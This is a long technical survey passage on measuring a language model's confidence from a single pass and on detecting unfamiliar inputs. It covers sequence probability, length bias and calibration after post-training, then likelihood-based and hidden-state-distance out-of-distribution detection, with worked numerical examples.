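The 0.41 is the probability that the model writes exactly these three tokens when sampling at a temperature of 1, and the 0.5 is the probability that it writes the third token after the first two. The geometric mean is not the probability of any event. None of the three numbers has to match the chance that the answer is right.

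The token entropy can't be computed from the three probabilities alone, because it also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose. The 0.45 in the table is the mean entropy if each step had only one alternative. If the remaining half of the probability at the third step were spread evenly over fifty tokens, the mean entropy would be 1.10 nats.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, is the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown a question with its own answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. This takes a second pass, but one that generates only a single token. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the sequence probability ranked answers better than P(True) without needing the extra pass.

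No score was best on all four tasks. Mean token entropy beat sequence probability on arithmetic, for example, by 0.816 to 0.791. On TruthfulQA all the scores in the table were weak, with AUROCs of about 0.63 or less for the four that need no second pass. The model got only 86 of the 817 questions right, so giving every answer the same base-rate probability would have produced a Brier score of 0.094. Sequence probability had a Brier score of 0.093 after a calibration step. A model that has learned a common misconception can assign high probability to every token when it repeats that misconception.

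### Length bias

Every token probability is at most 1, so adding a token can't raise their product. Ten tokens at 0.9 have a sequence probability of 0.35, and thirty have 0.04, although each token is equally probable. The geometric mean removes this effect, since it is 0.9 at any length. But it can stay high even when one token is improbable. If a thirty-token answer contains one guessed date with a probability of 0.1, and every other token has 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.92, which is higher than for an answer in which every token has 0.9.

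Experiments disagree about whether normalising for length helps. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) tested three pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on question answering, translation and summarisation. It scored each confidence measure by how much the average quality of the outputs rises when one discards the most doubtful, where 0 is discarding at random and 1 is discarding in the best possible order. Perplexity, which is normalised for length, did better than sequence probability in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. On question answering with Llama 3.1, perplexity scored 0.53 and sequence probability 0.40.

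By contrast, Xu and colleagues found the unnormalised sequence probability clearly better on average than the normalised one, with most of the difference coming from MLQA (0.812 against 0.694). *TokUR* (2025) reports that normalisation lowered the AUROC of log-likelihood on three sets of mathematics problems. On those sets, answer length alone was a competitive score when shorter answers counted as more confident. In *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), the unnormalised score had the higher AUROC in 12 of 15 combinations of model and question set.

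One explanation is that an answer's length is evidence of whether it is correct. A model that doesn't know an answer may ramble, and a long derivation has more places to go wrong, so a "bias" against long answers would help to find errors. In translation, where the source text largely fixes the length, the same bias would add mostly noise. But this can't be the full explanation, because perplexity also did better on the question sets that Vashurin and colleagues used, which included trivia and school mathematics.

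The grading method may also affect how well a score appears to perform. Nguyen, Gupta and Le count an answer as right if its word overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE-L) exceeds 0.3. Extra words lower the overlap, so if the reference is "Canberra", the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong. Because this grading penalises long answers, a confidence score that is also biased against length looks better at predicting correctness. Their results for Gemma-7B on science questions are consistent with this. With a lenient threshold of 0.1, the length-normalised score had a higher AUROC than unnormalised sequence probability (0.751 against 0.726), but with a strict threshold of 0.5, sequence probability was slightly ahead (0.823 against 0.818). Changing the threshold moved the AUROC of sequence probability by about 0.10, more than most differences between the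 methods compared.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) notes that even length-normalised scores remain poorly calibrated to output quality. Dividing a score by the number of tokens is only one guess at how it should change with length.

### Probability split among wordings

A sequence probability belongs to one string of tokens, and other strings may express the same answer. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives an example from medical triage. For one prompt, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. A harmless rewording of the prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of the urgent meaning stays at 0.60.

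Someone who sees only one generated phrase sees a probability of 0.45 or 0.40. The probability of a string can therefore only understate the probability that the model gives to its meaning. The size of the understatement varies between answers, which can change their ranking, because a person's name has few alternative wordings while an explanation may have thousands. Vashurin and colleagues point out that adding up the probabilities of the wordings isn't feasible with a single sample, which also doesn't show how flat the rest of the distribution is. Semantic entropy solves the first problem by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, which takes ten times as much computation.

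Normalising for length doesn't correct for probability being split between phrasings of the same answer, and token entropy has the same defect. When a reply could equally well begin with "Paris" or with "It is Paris", the entropy of the first token is high even if every likely reply names Paris. P(True) avoids the split because its question concerns one finished answer and the reply is a single word, so its mediocre AUROC is a little disappointing. When the possible answers are known in advance, one can also list the acceptable phrases for each and add up their probabilities, as Dixon does.

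Despite these defects, single-answer scores can compete with sampling methods. In tests by Vashurin and colleagues, perplexity beat semantic entropy in all nine combinations of model and task, although the answer being scored was the most probable of several samples. Their own method multiplies a single-answer score by the answer's average dissimilarity to other samples. It improved on perplexity in eight of the nine combinations, but it needs the extra samples.

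### Newer methods

Averages over an answer hide the place where the uncertainty occurred, and TRACE tries to recover it. During the one generation, it records two numbers for each token: the surprisal, which is −ln p for the chosen token, and the entropy of the whole next-token prediction. It then combines three quantities into a risk score:

risk = 0.4 × (entropy weighted towards early tokens) + 0.4 × (highest average entropy of any four neighbouring tokens) + 0.2 × (total surprisal ÷ T^¼)

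T is the number of tokens, and the confidence is exp(−risk). The last term partly normalises for length, dividing the surprisal of a thirty-token answer by about 2.3. Full normalisation would divide it by 30, and sequence log-probability would leave it undivided.

A direct test by Xu and colleagues supports the emphasis on peaks. They took the one-third of answers with the lowest average risk and split them by how far the riskiest stretch rose above the average. Of the answers with a marked peak, 55% were wrong, compared with 22% of those without one, although the average risk of the peaked answers was only slightly higher.

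The gain in the final score is smaller. TRACE raised the average AUROC from 0.758 for sequence probability to 0.772, but its Brier score after calibration was slightly worse (0.154 against 0.149). A second version, TRACE+, achieved an AUROC of 0.792 and a Brier score of 0.137. It fits a logistic regression to several features of the same generation, such as early entropy, the trend in entropy and the length of the answer, so it needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong. By default, Xu and colleagues set aside 35% of the data for this. The baselines had access to the same marked answers, but each could use them only to rescale a single number, which gives TRACE+ an advantage unrelated to peaks.

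Length accounts for a good part of that advantage across the whole set. Without the length feature, the AUROC of TRACE+ fell to 0.757, level with plain sequence probability. But TRACE+ also had the best scores within groups of short, medium and long answers, so Xu and colleagues argue that it isn't only a measure of length. These findings are compatible, since the local features can still help among answers of similar length.

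The fitted probabilities also depend on the task. When Xu and colleagues fitted TRACE+ on three of the question sets and applied it to the fourth, it ranked answers about as well as the best baseline. But its Brier score on MLQA was 0.347, worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would give.

*Probabilities Are All You Need* proposes a method called PRO that sounds even cheaper, since it uses only the probabilities of answers. It estimates the entropy over all possible answers from the K most likely ones, with probabilities p₁ ≥ … ≥ p_K:

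PRO = −ln p_K − Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p_K)

This is a lower bound on the true entropy. Every answer outside the top K has a probability of at most p_K, so its surprisal is at least −ln p_K, and the formula uses this minimum in place of each unknown surprisal. With K = 1, the formula reduces to the surprisal of the most probable answer.

To find the top answers, Nguyen, Gupta and Le generate ten for each question and keep those whose probability exceeds a threshold. They tune the threshold on about 100 further questions for every combination of model and question set, which at ten answers per question adds about a thousand generations per combination. PRO therefore needs about as much computation as semantic entropy would without its entailment checks. Its average AUROC was 0.739, which is 0.024 higher than the 0.715 for the best answer alone, while semantic entropy reached 0.618.

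In one published example, Gemma-7B was asked for the sixth president of the United States and produced "John Quincy Adams" three times. The calculation counts that answer's probability of 0.455 each time. These three terms add up to 1.37, but the probabilities of distinct answers cannot total more than 1, so the lower bound no longer holds. Counting each answer once would change the score from 0.40 to 1.36. Because repetitions lower the score, PRO computed this way partly measures agreement among samples, which may explain some of its success.

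### Are the raw probabilities calibrated?

How well a classifier's single-pass probabilities are calibrated depends on the model. The deep networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident, while later model families were often better calibrated.

The standard reference for language models is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which compared the model before and after post-training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which uses example dialogues, and often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the now-usual view that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training makes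 their calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

One possible reason is the difference between the two training objectives. Pretraining minimises the average of −ln p, which is a proper score like the Brier score, so if "B" is the right continuation in 70% of similar contexts, the best probability to give it is 0.7. When the model is instead trained on a reward for the better answer, and "B" gets more reward on average than "C", moving probability from "C" to "B" always increases the expected reward, up to a probability of 1. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for drifting far from the pretrained model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also repeats an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better policy.

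*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studies the probability a model gives to each answer's meaning, pooling different wordings of the same answer. Nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated in this sense when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could reasoning before answering, which made pretrained models underconfident.

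*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the pretrained Llama 2 with its chat version on reworded questions. Rewording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers, while the pretrained model was well calibrated on individual wordings.

The chat format may cause part of the damage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format, where a reply often opens with "Sure" or "Certainly" and the probability of the first token carries little information about the answer. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-trained models were more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

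### Calibration over long texts

Multiple-choice questions test one token at a time, while Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, ask whether a model's uncertainty is right on average over a long text. They call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its loss on human-written text. For example, a model that gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats. If the first outcome occurs 90% of the time, the loss is also 0.33. If it occurs only 70% of the time, the loss is 0.76, which is higher than the entropy and indicates that the model is overconfident.

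Cao and colleagues tested pretrained models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming solutions. On human text, the loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on. In the models' own text, the entropy per token kept rising above that loss over about a thousand tokens. Cao and colleagues attribute this rise to accumulating errors. A model occasionally samples a token that was rare in its training data, and the odd context makes every later prediction less certain.

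Larger models were hardly better calibrated on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law in which the calibration error falls as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times as large has an error only about 11% smaller. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size halves the error. They suggest this is because ordinary language has a longer tail of rare items than code, so even a huge training set leaves many items seen only once. Instruction tuning reduced entropy but raised loss, and in the largest models entropy ended up too low.

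These are averages over whole texts and don't measure whether any answer is right, but they imply another length bias. If entropy per token rises with position, a pretrained model's long generations will have higher mean token entropy than its short ones, and dividing by length won't remove the difference.

### Small models

Mudgal (2026) claims in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* that token entropy fails altogether as a confidence measure in models with a few hundred million to a billion parameters. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and question set, mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits whether the answer was right or wrong. The models tended to reply with a single letter or word at a probability above 0.999.

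This would be an important limit on measures that take little compute, but the evidence is weak. The 35 combinations involve only four small models, with 20 to 50 questions in each. One example is also inconsistent. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, five draws would include three or more other letters less than once in ten million attempts, so the recorded entropy can't describe the distribution that produced the samples. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found good calibration in pretrained models of similar size, so small size alone is unlikely to be the cause.

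### Questions with several right answers

A model can also split its probability among several different correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built a set of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years, so widening the range adds correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge required.

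The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in per cent.

| | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 61.7 |
| Confidence from perplexity | 77.6 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 75.4 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 35.9 |

Questions with more right answers were easier, but confidence on them was lower. The confidence from perplexity was 30 points too high with one right answer and 9 points too high with six. The gap shrank only because two errors partly cancelled. When Wang and colleagues mixed questions with different numbers of right answers, AUROC fell for most methods, because confidence was lower on the questions that the model answered better.

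Agreement among samples changed most, from nearly calibrated to 26 points too low. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because the names of different prizewinners have different meanings. P(True) changed least, which fits with its scoring one answer at a time. The problem was also worse for models that had learned more. Agreement fell by 15 points between questions with one right answer and questions with six for the 70-billion-parameter model, but by only 6 for its 8-billion-parameter relative, perhaps because the larger model could produce more of the right answers.

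### Word entropy and the uncertainty of the problem

In all these studies the true uncertainty is unknown, so researchers can only count right and wrong answers. Dixon instead constructed 520 artificial cases in which the correct probabilities of three possible states follow exactly from the evidence. He gave the evidence to two small OpenAI models and computed the probabilities of the permitted responses. The entropy of these raw probabilities correlated at about −0.001 with the entropy of the correct probabilities. After a calibration step fitted on 240 of the cases, the correlation was 0.742.

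A simple correction can recover a lot even when raw entropy has no correlation at all, because entropy discards which state the model prefers. Suppose the correct log-odds of the first of two states are −2, 0 and 2 in three cases, and the model triples these and adds 6, giving raw log-odds of 0, 6 and 12. Its entropy is highest in the first case, where the correct probability is 0.12, and almost zero in the second, where it is 0.5. Raw entropy is useless here, but subtracting 6 from the raw log-odds and dividing by 3 recovers the correct probabilities exactly. Dixon's correction is also a linear map between log-odds. The fitted maps implied that the models' raw log-odds changed nearly twice as much as the correct ones, or more, so the raw probabilities were too extreme.

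The raw probabilities also depended on the order of information in the prompt. In a small test with 24 cases, the calibrated result stayed within a preset tolerance after paraphrasing 94% of the time for one model and 100% for the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states, without changing the content, reduced these figures to 71% and 81%, respectively.

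## Can a model tell when an input is unfamiliar?

A classifier's softmax probabilities always add up to 1. If its only classes are cats and dogs, it has to divide all the probability between them even when the photograph shows an aeroplane, and it can give most of it to one class. Researchers have therefore looked for separate measures of how familiar an input is.

The obvious measure of how familiar an input is to a classifier is p(x), the probability that a generative model trained on the same data assigns to the input. The idea dates back at least to Christopher Bishop in 1994. If p(x) is very low, the training data probably contained few similar examples, so one should ignore the classifier's prediction. The check requires one forward pass through a second model.

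### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that this idea can fail badly. They trained Glow, a generative image model, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the likelihood of new CIFAR-10 photographs and of images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They also trained a second Glow model on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives their results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

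| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. An image in CIFAR-10 or SVHN has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Histograms showed that nearly the whole SVHN distribution had shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few outliers can't explain the averages. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, behaved the same way, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models changed almost nothing. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

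Glow is a normalizing flow. It uses an invertible function f to turn each image x into a vector z that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and computes

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the first term was slightly lower for house numbers, as one would hope, but the second term was higher by a larger amount. They then built a version of Glow in which the second term is the same for every image, and house numbers still had the higher likelihood.

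Their explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixels have roughly the same mean but a smaller variance. In one dimension, the log-density of a standard Gaussian is −0.92 − x²/2. Data drawn from that Gaussian have an average log-density of −1.42, while data with the same mean but a variance of 0.5 average −1.17, even though the model was fitted to the first kind. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, this difference of 0.25 nats would add up to 768. For the constant-stretch version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar approximation, in which the likelihood gap depends on the difference in pixel variance. It predicts that greying an image, which pulls its pixel values towards the middle, should raise its likelihood, and greying did raise it. The approximation is crude and assumes equal means, but it explains why training five models didn't help, since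 the predicted gap has the same sign for any setting of the weights.

### Typicality

An unusually high density can be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the log-density at a distance r from the centre is about −919 − r²/2 nats, so it is highest at the centre, where it is −919. But the squared distance of a random sample from the centre is a sum of 1,000 terms that each average 1, so samples lie near a radius of √1,000, or about 32, where the log-density is about −1,419. Practically no sample lands near the centre, even though the log-density there is about 500 nats higher than at an ordinary sample.

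Volume explains the difference. Moving from a radius of 16 to 32 lowers the log-density by about 380 nats, but the volume of a thin shell at that radius grows by a factor of 2^999, which adds 692 nats to its logarithm. The shell where nearly all samples lie is called the typical set. The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, and the log-density at the centre is roughly 22 standard deviations above the samples' mean.

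In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that house numbers occupy a similar position in a model of photographs. In support, they pointed out that their FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried but never generated one. Their typicality test rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as too low:

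1. Average −log p(x) over the training images, which estimates the model's entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M images from held-out images of the same kind, and record how far the average of each batch is from the training average. Set a threshold that 99% of these batches stay under.
3. Compute the average for a new batch of M images and flag the batch if it is farther from the training average than the threshold, in either direction.

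With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It fixed the best-known failure, but only for batches whose images all come from the same source, so it helps much less when a system has to judge one photograph at a time.

The test also cannot detect unfamiliar images whose average likelihood matches the training images'. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. When Glow was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did. Any threshold that flagged the CIFAR images would therefore have flagged the new faces too.

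The problem may also come from estimation error rather than typicality. According to an objection recounted in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), the true density of photographs may be tiny at an image of a house number, and the model may have learned that density badly. If so, better generative models should fix the problem. A typicality test can work under either explanation, so its success is not enough to decide between them.

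### Correcting for complexity

Simple images tend to get high likelihoods whatever they show. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, demonstrated this with images of pure noise. They averaged the noise over larger and larger blocks until one colour was left, and the likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose at every step. They also measured each image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. Across their data sets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10, so compressed size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the models' likelihoods did.

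Their correction subtracts one from the other:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with both terms in bits per dimension. A higher S means a less familiar image. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 5.0 after compression, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.0. The likelihood favours the house number, but S is −1.5 for the photograph and −0.6 for the house number. The model describes the photograph much better than a general-purpose compressor does, and has less of an advantage on the house number.

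In the table below, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen image from the listed collection scores as less familiar than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training image.

| Images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
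| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10, unseen | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works on single images and reverses the SVHN result, but it does little for photographs of similar complexity, such as those in CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. New CIFAR-10 photographs should score 0.5, but with Glow their corrected score is 0.618 (last row). Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 is therefore probably due to the model not having seen those images before, rather than to their being a different kind of image.

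*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several other corrections and notes that they all use only one or a few summary numbers. One of them, WAIC, penalises inputs on which the likelihoods of several separately trained models differ, so it takes more compute than a single model, and Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance. The original failure may be mostly limited to data such as images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why it is rare in tabular data.

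### Why a perfect density would not be enough

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that even an accurate p(x) answers a different question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x comes from some new distribution are proportional to

p(x | new) / p(x)

so p(x) supplies only the denominator. An input that is rare in the training data may be even rarer elsewhere.

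They illustrate this with familiar data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and new data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that has learned the familiar distribution perfectly ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below all the data ranks larger inputs as less familiar, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible. If the new data had mean −2 instead, the second model's AUROC would be 0.08. The example shows that no density model can be best at detecting every kind of novelty.

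Seen this way, the complexity correction is a guess at the missing numerator, with a compressor standing in for everything that isn't in the training data. Li and colleagues tested flow models of different sizes on CelebA and found that those that fitted faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. This is some evidence against the idea that better density models will solve the problem, though it covers only one pair of data sets and one type of model.

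### Distances between hidden states

With a trained classifier, one can use less compute to check whether an input is unfamiliar, by measuring how far its hidden state lies from the hidden states of the training examples. The hidden state is the vector at one of the classifier's inner layers, which the forward pass already computes. Most methods use the last layer before the logits.

The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in units of the training data's own spread. One computes the mean hidden state μ_c for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. For a new hidden state h, the squared distance is

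min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, and the examples of a class have a standard deviation of 2 along the first and 0.5 along the second. A point 2 units from the class mean along the first dimension is one standard deviation away, while a point 2 units from the mean along the second is four standard deviations away, even though both points are at the same ordinary distance from the mean.

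The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including many that don't indicate novelty. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance to one more Gaussian, fitted to the whole training set without regard to class. Deviations that are equally unusual for one class and for the whole training set then cancel out. The complexity correction also subtracts a general score from a specific one.

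Both distances assume that the classes form elliptical clusters. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that such assumptions may not hold for every network and data set, and proposes measuring how much a new example would increase the diversity of each class. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid the assumption more simply, by using the distance to the k-th closest training example. But they have to store and search the training set's hidden states. At 2,048 numbers per hidden state, ImageNet's 1.3 million training images require storing about 2.6 billion numbers.

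Other methods change how the network is trained. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, sort these methods by how they shape the hidden states and how they turn them into an uncertainty score. Three well-known ones each need only a single forward pass:

- Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class. The log-density of the resulting mixture is the familiarity score.
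- Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) replaces the softmax with one learned centre per class. In simplified form, the score for a class at distance d is exp(−d²/2σ²), which is 0.61 at d = σ and 0.01 at d = 3σ. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so an aeroplane can be far from both "cat" and "dog".
- The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. By contrast, an ordinary last layer can become more confident as a hidden state moves farther from the boundary between classes.

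### Feature collapse

These methods fail if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to familiar hidden states, which is known as feature collapse. Classifiers are prone to this because they learn only what helps separate their classes. For example, a network might receive two numbers and keep only the first because the second never mattered in training. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 100) would then have identical hidden states, so no distance or density computed from those states could distinguish them.

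Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance at detecting the dogs as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.537.

One remedy is to make the network preserve distances. For any two inputs x and x′, the mapping f from input to hidden state should satisfy

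a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

The lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing to the same hidden state. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the hidden state. DUQ encourages both bounds with a gradient penalty, which slows training. SNGP and DDU use spectral normalisation, which takes less compute.

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation rescales the matrix to keep this factor within a limit c. In an ordinary layer this gives only an upper bound on distances, since a matrix of zeros is also within the limit. It also gives a lower bound in residual networks, where each layer turns its input h into h + g(h). If g stretches distances by at most c, and c is less than 1, two hidden states at a distance D end up between (1 − c)D and (1 + c)D apart. With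 c = 0.9, they remain at least a tenth of their original distance apart.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Ten such layers guarantee only one ten-billionth (0.1¹⁰) of the original distance, so different inputs can still collapse together almost, though not completely. The bound also preserves distance between raw inputs, which for images means pixel differences. Shifting a striped pattern by one stripe changes nearly every pixel, but the result would hardly look unfamiliar to a person. Postels and colleagues note that the usual approximations of spectral normalisation may be suboptimal and that researchers don't fully understand how it interacts with network design and training. In their experiments, some ways of regularising hidden states were only weakly related to how well the methods detected unfamiliar inputs, and calibration was poor under distribution shift.

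Alternatively, a network can learn to reconstruct its input from its hidden states, or use only invertible layers, so that it doesn't lose information before the last step. Invertible networks that use the likelihood of the input as their score have the same problem with house numbers.

Even without collapse, a distance may give weight to the wrong directions. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance in four ImageNet classifiers to the directions that best separated ImageNet from one collection of new images. This raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one collection made detection of others worse, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of new images to expect. In a related test, detection steadily improved as they made the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance fit the training data worse.

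They also trained a linear classifier on hidden states from both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate the best that any method could do. Even with hidden states from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1 on one difficult collection. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear method might find differences that a linear classifier misses.

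### Unfamiliar prompts

A language model already computes a probability for every token of its prompt before it answers, so calculating the prompt's perplexity takes almost no extra computation. The formula is the same as for the perplexity of an answer, but applied to the user's text.

Prompt perplexity depends on content as well as wording. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses the perplexity of research abstracts to measure how surprising their ideas are. Replacing words with synonyms usually changed the score by less than half a standard deviation.

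As with answers, averaging over a prompt's tokens can hide a single improbable one, such as the name of a rare drug that the whole question is about. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) therefore compares prompts token by token to check whether a difference in perplexity comes from the words that matter. Perplexity also depends heavily on the training data. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) points out that perplexity values can't be compared directly between models or data sets, so each needs its own threshold.

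The alternative is to compare hidden states. The survey by Ou and colleagues lists the Mahalanobis distance and its relative form among the methods for language models that need little compute, since both take one pass and no further training of the model. Choosing the reference data is difficult. An image classifier has a definite training set, but the training text of a large language model runs to trillions of tokens and is often secret, so in practice one measures the distance to a smaller collection of prompts. The distance from 5,000 customer-service questions shows whether a prompt resembles those questions, but a question about Roman history could be far from them and still be very familiar to the model.

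### Ambiguous inputs

A familiar input can also be ambiguous. "Where is the bank?" is an ordinary sentence, but "bank" could mean a financial institution or a riverside. This uncertainty is aleatoric for a model that sees only the sentence. The study of Chinese sentences found that log-probabilities may be a poor signal of ambiguity, and that language models did poorly at identifying it when asked.

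In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) looked for ambiguity in hidden states. They paired ambiguous sentences with rewrites that remove the ambiguity. For each layer and type of ambiguity, they subtracted the clear sentence's hidden state from the ambiguous sentence's and averaged the differences across pairs to get a direction v. They then added a multiple of v to the hidden states while the model judged whether a sentence was ambiguous. In the lower-middle layers, this changed the model's judgement more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones.

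Adding the direction while the model answered questions improved calibration only occasionally. Nikas and colleagues therefore used the directions in a fine-tuning method called DART, which trains the model on questions with known answers and penalizes changes to its hidden states in any direction not associated with ambiguity. The penalty is strongest where the model already gives the right answer a high probability.

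The table shows their results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on AmbigQA, a set of questions that can often be read in several ways. Confidence is the length-normalised probability of the answer. Calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins, and F1 measures word overlap with reference answers.

| Method | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Adding the ambiguity direction | 0.458 | 0.504 |
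| Ordinary fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the task. The ambiguity directions lowered the error by about another 0.04, but F1 was somewhat lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. They did better than random directions, which suggests that they contain information useful for confidence. But Nikas and colleagues did not separate ambiguity from general uncertainty or difficulty, and they say the result doesn't prove that they found representations of ambiguity itself. The method improves output confidence but doesn't give each prompt a separate ambiguity score.

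### Novelty and error

Even a perfect novelty detector can miss most of a model's errors, because familiar inputs can be hard to classify, like a blurred photo of a husky. It will also flag unfamiliar inputs that are easy to classify, like a pencil sketch of a cat.

Suppose a model gets 90% of 900 familiar inputs right and 70% of 100 unfamiliar ones. It makes 90 errors on the familiar inputs and 30 on the unfamiliar ones. A perfect novelty detector, with an AUROC of 1 for telling the groups apart, flags all 100 unfamiliar inputs, but this catches only 30 of the 120 errors and also flags 70 right answers. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.59. If the unfamiliar inputs instead belong to classes the model has never seen, all its answers to them are wrong. The same detector then catches 100 of 190 errors, and its AUROC for errors rises to 0.76. So how well a novelty detector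 finds errors depends on the kind of novelty, and in both cases it misses the 90 errors on familiar inputs.

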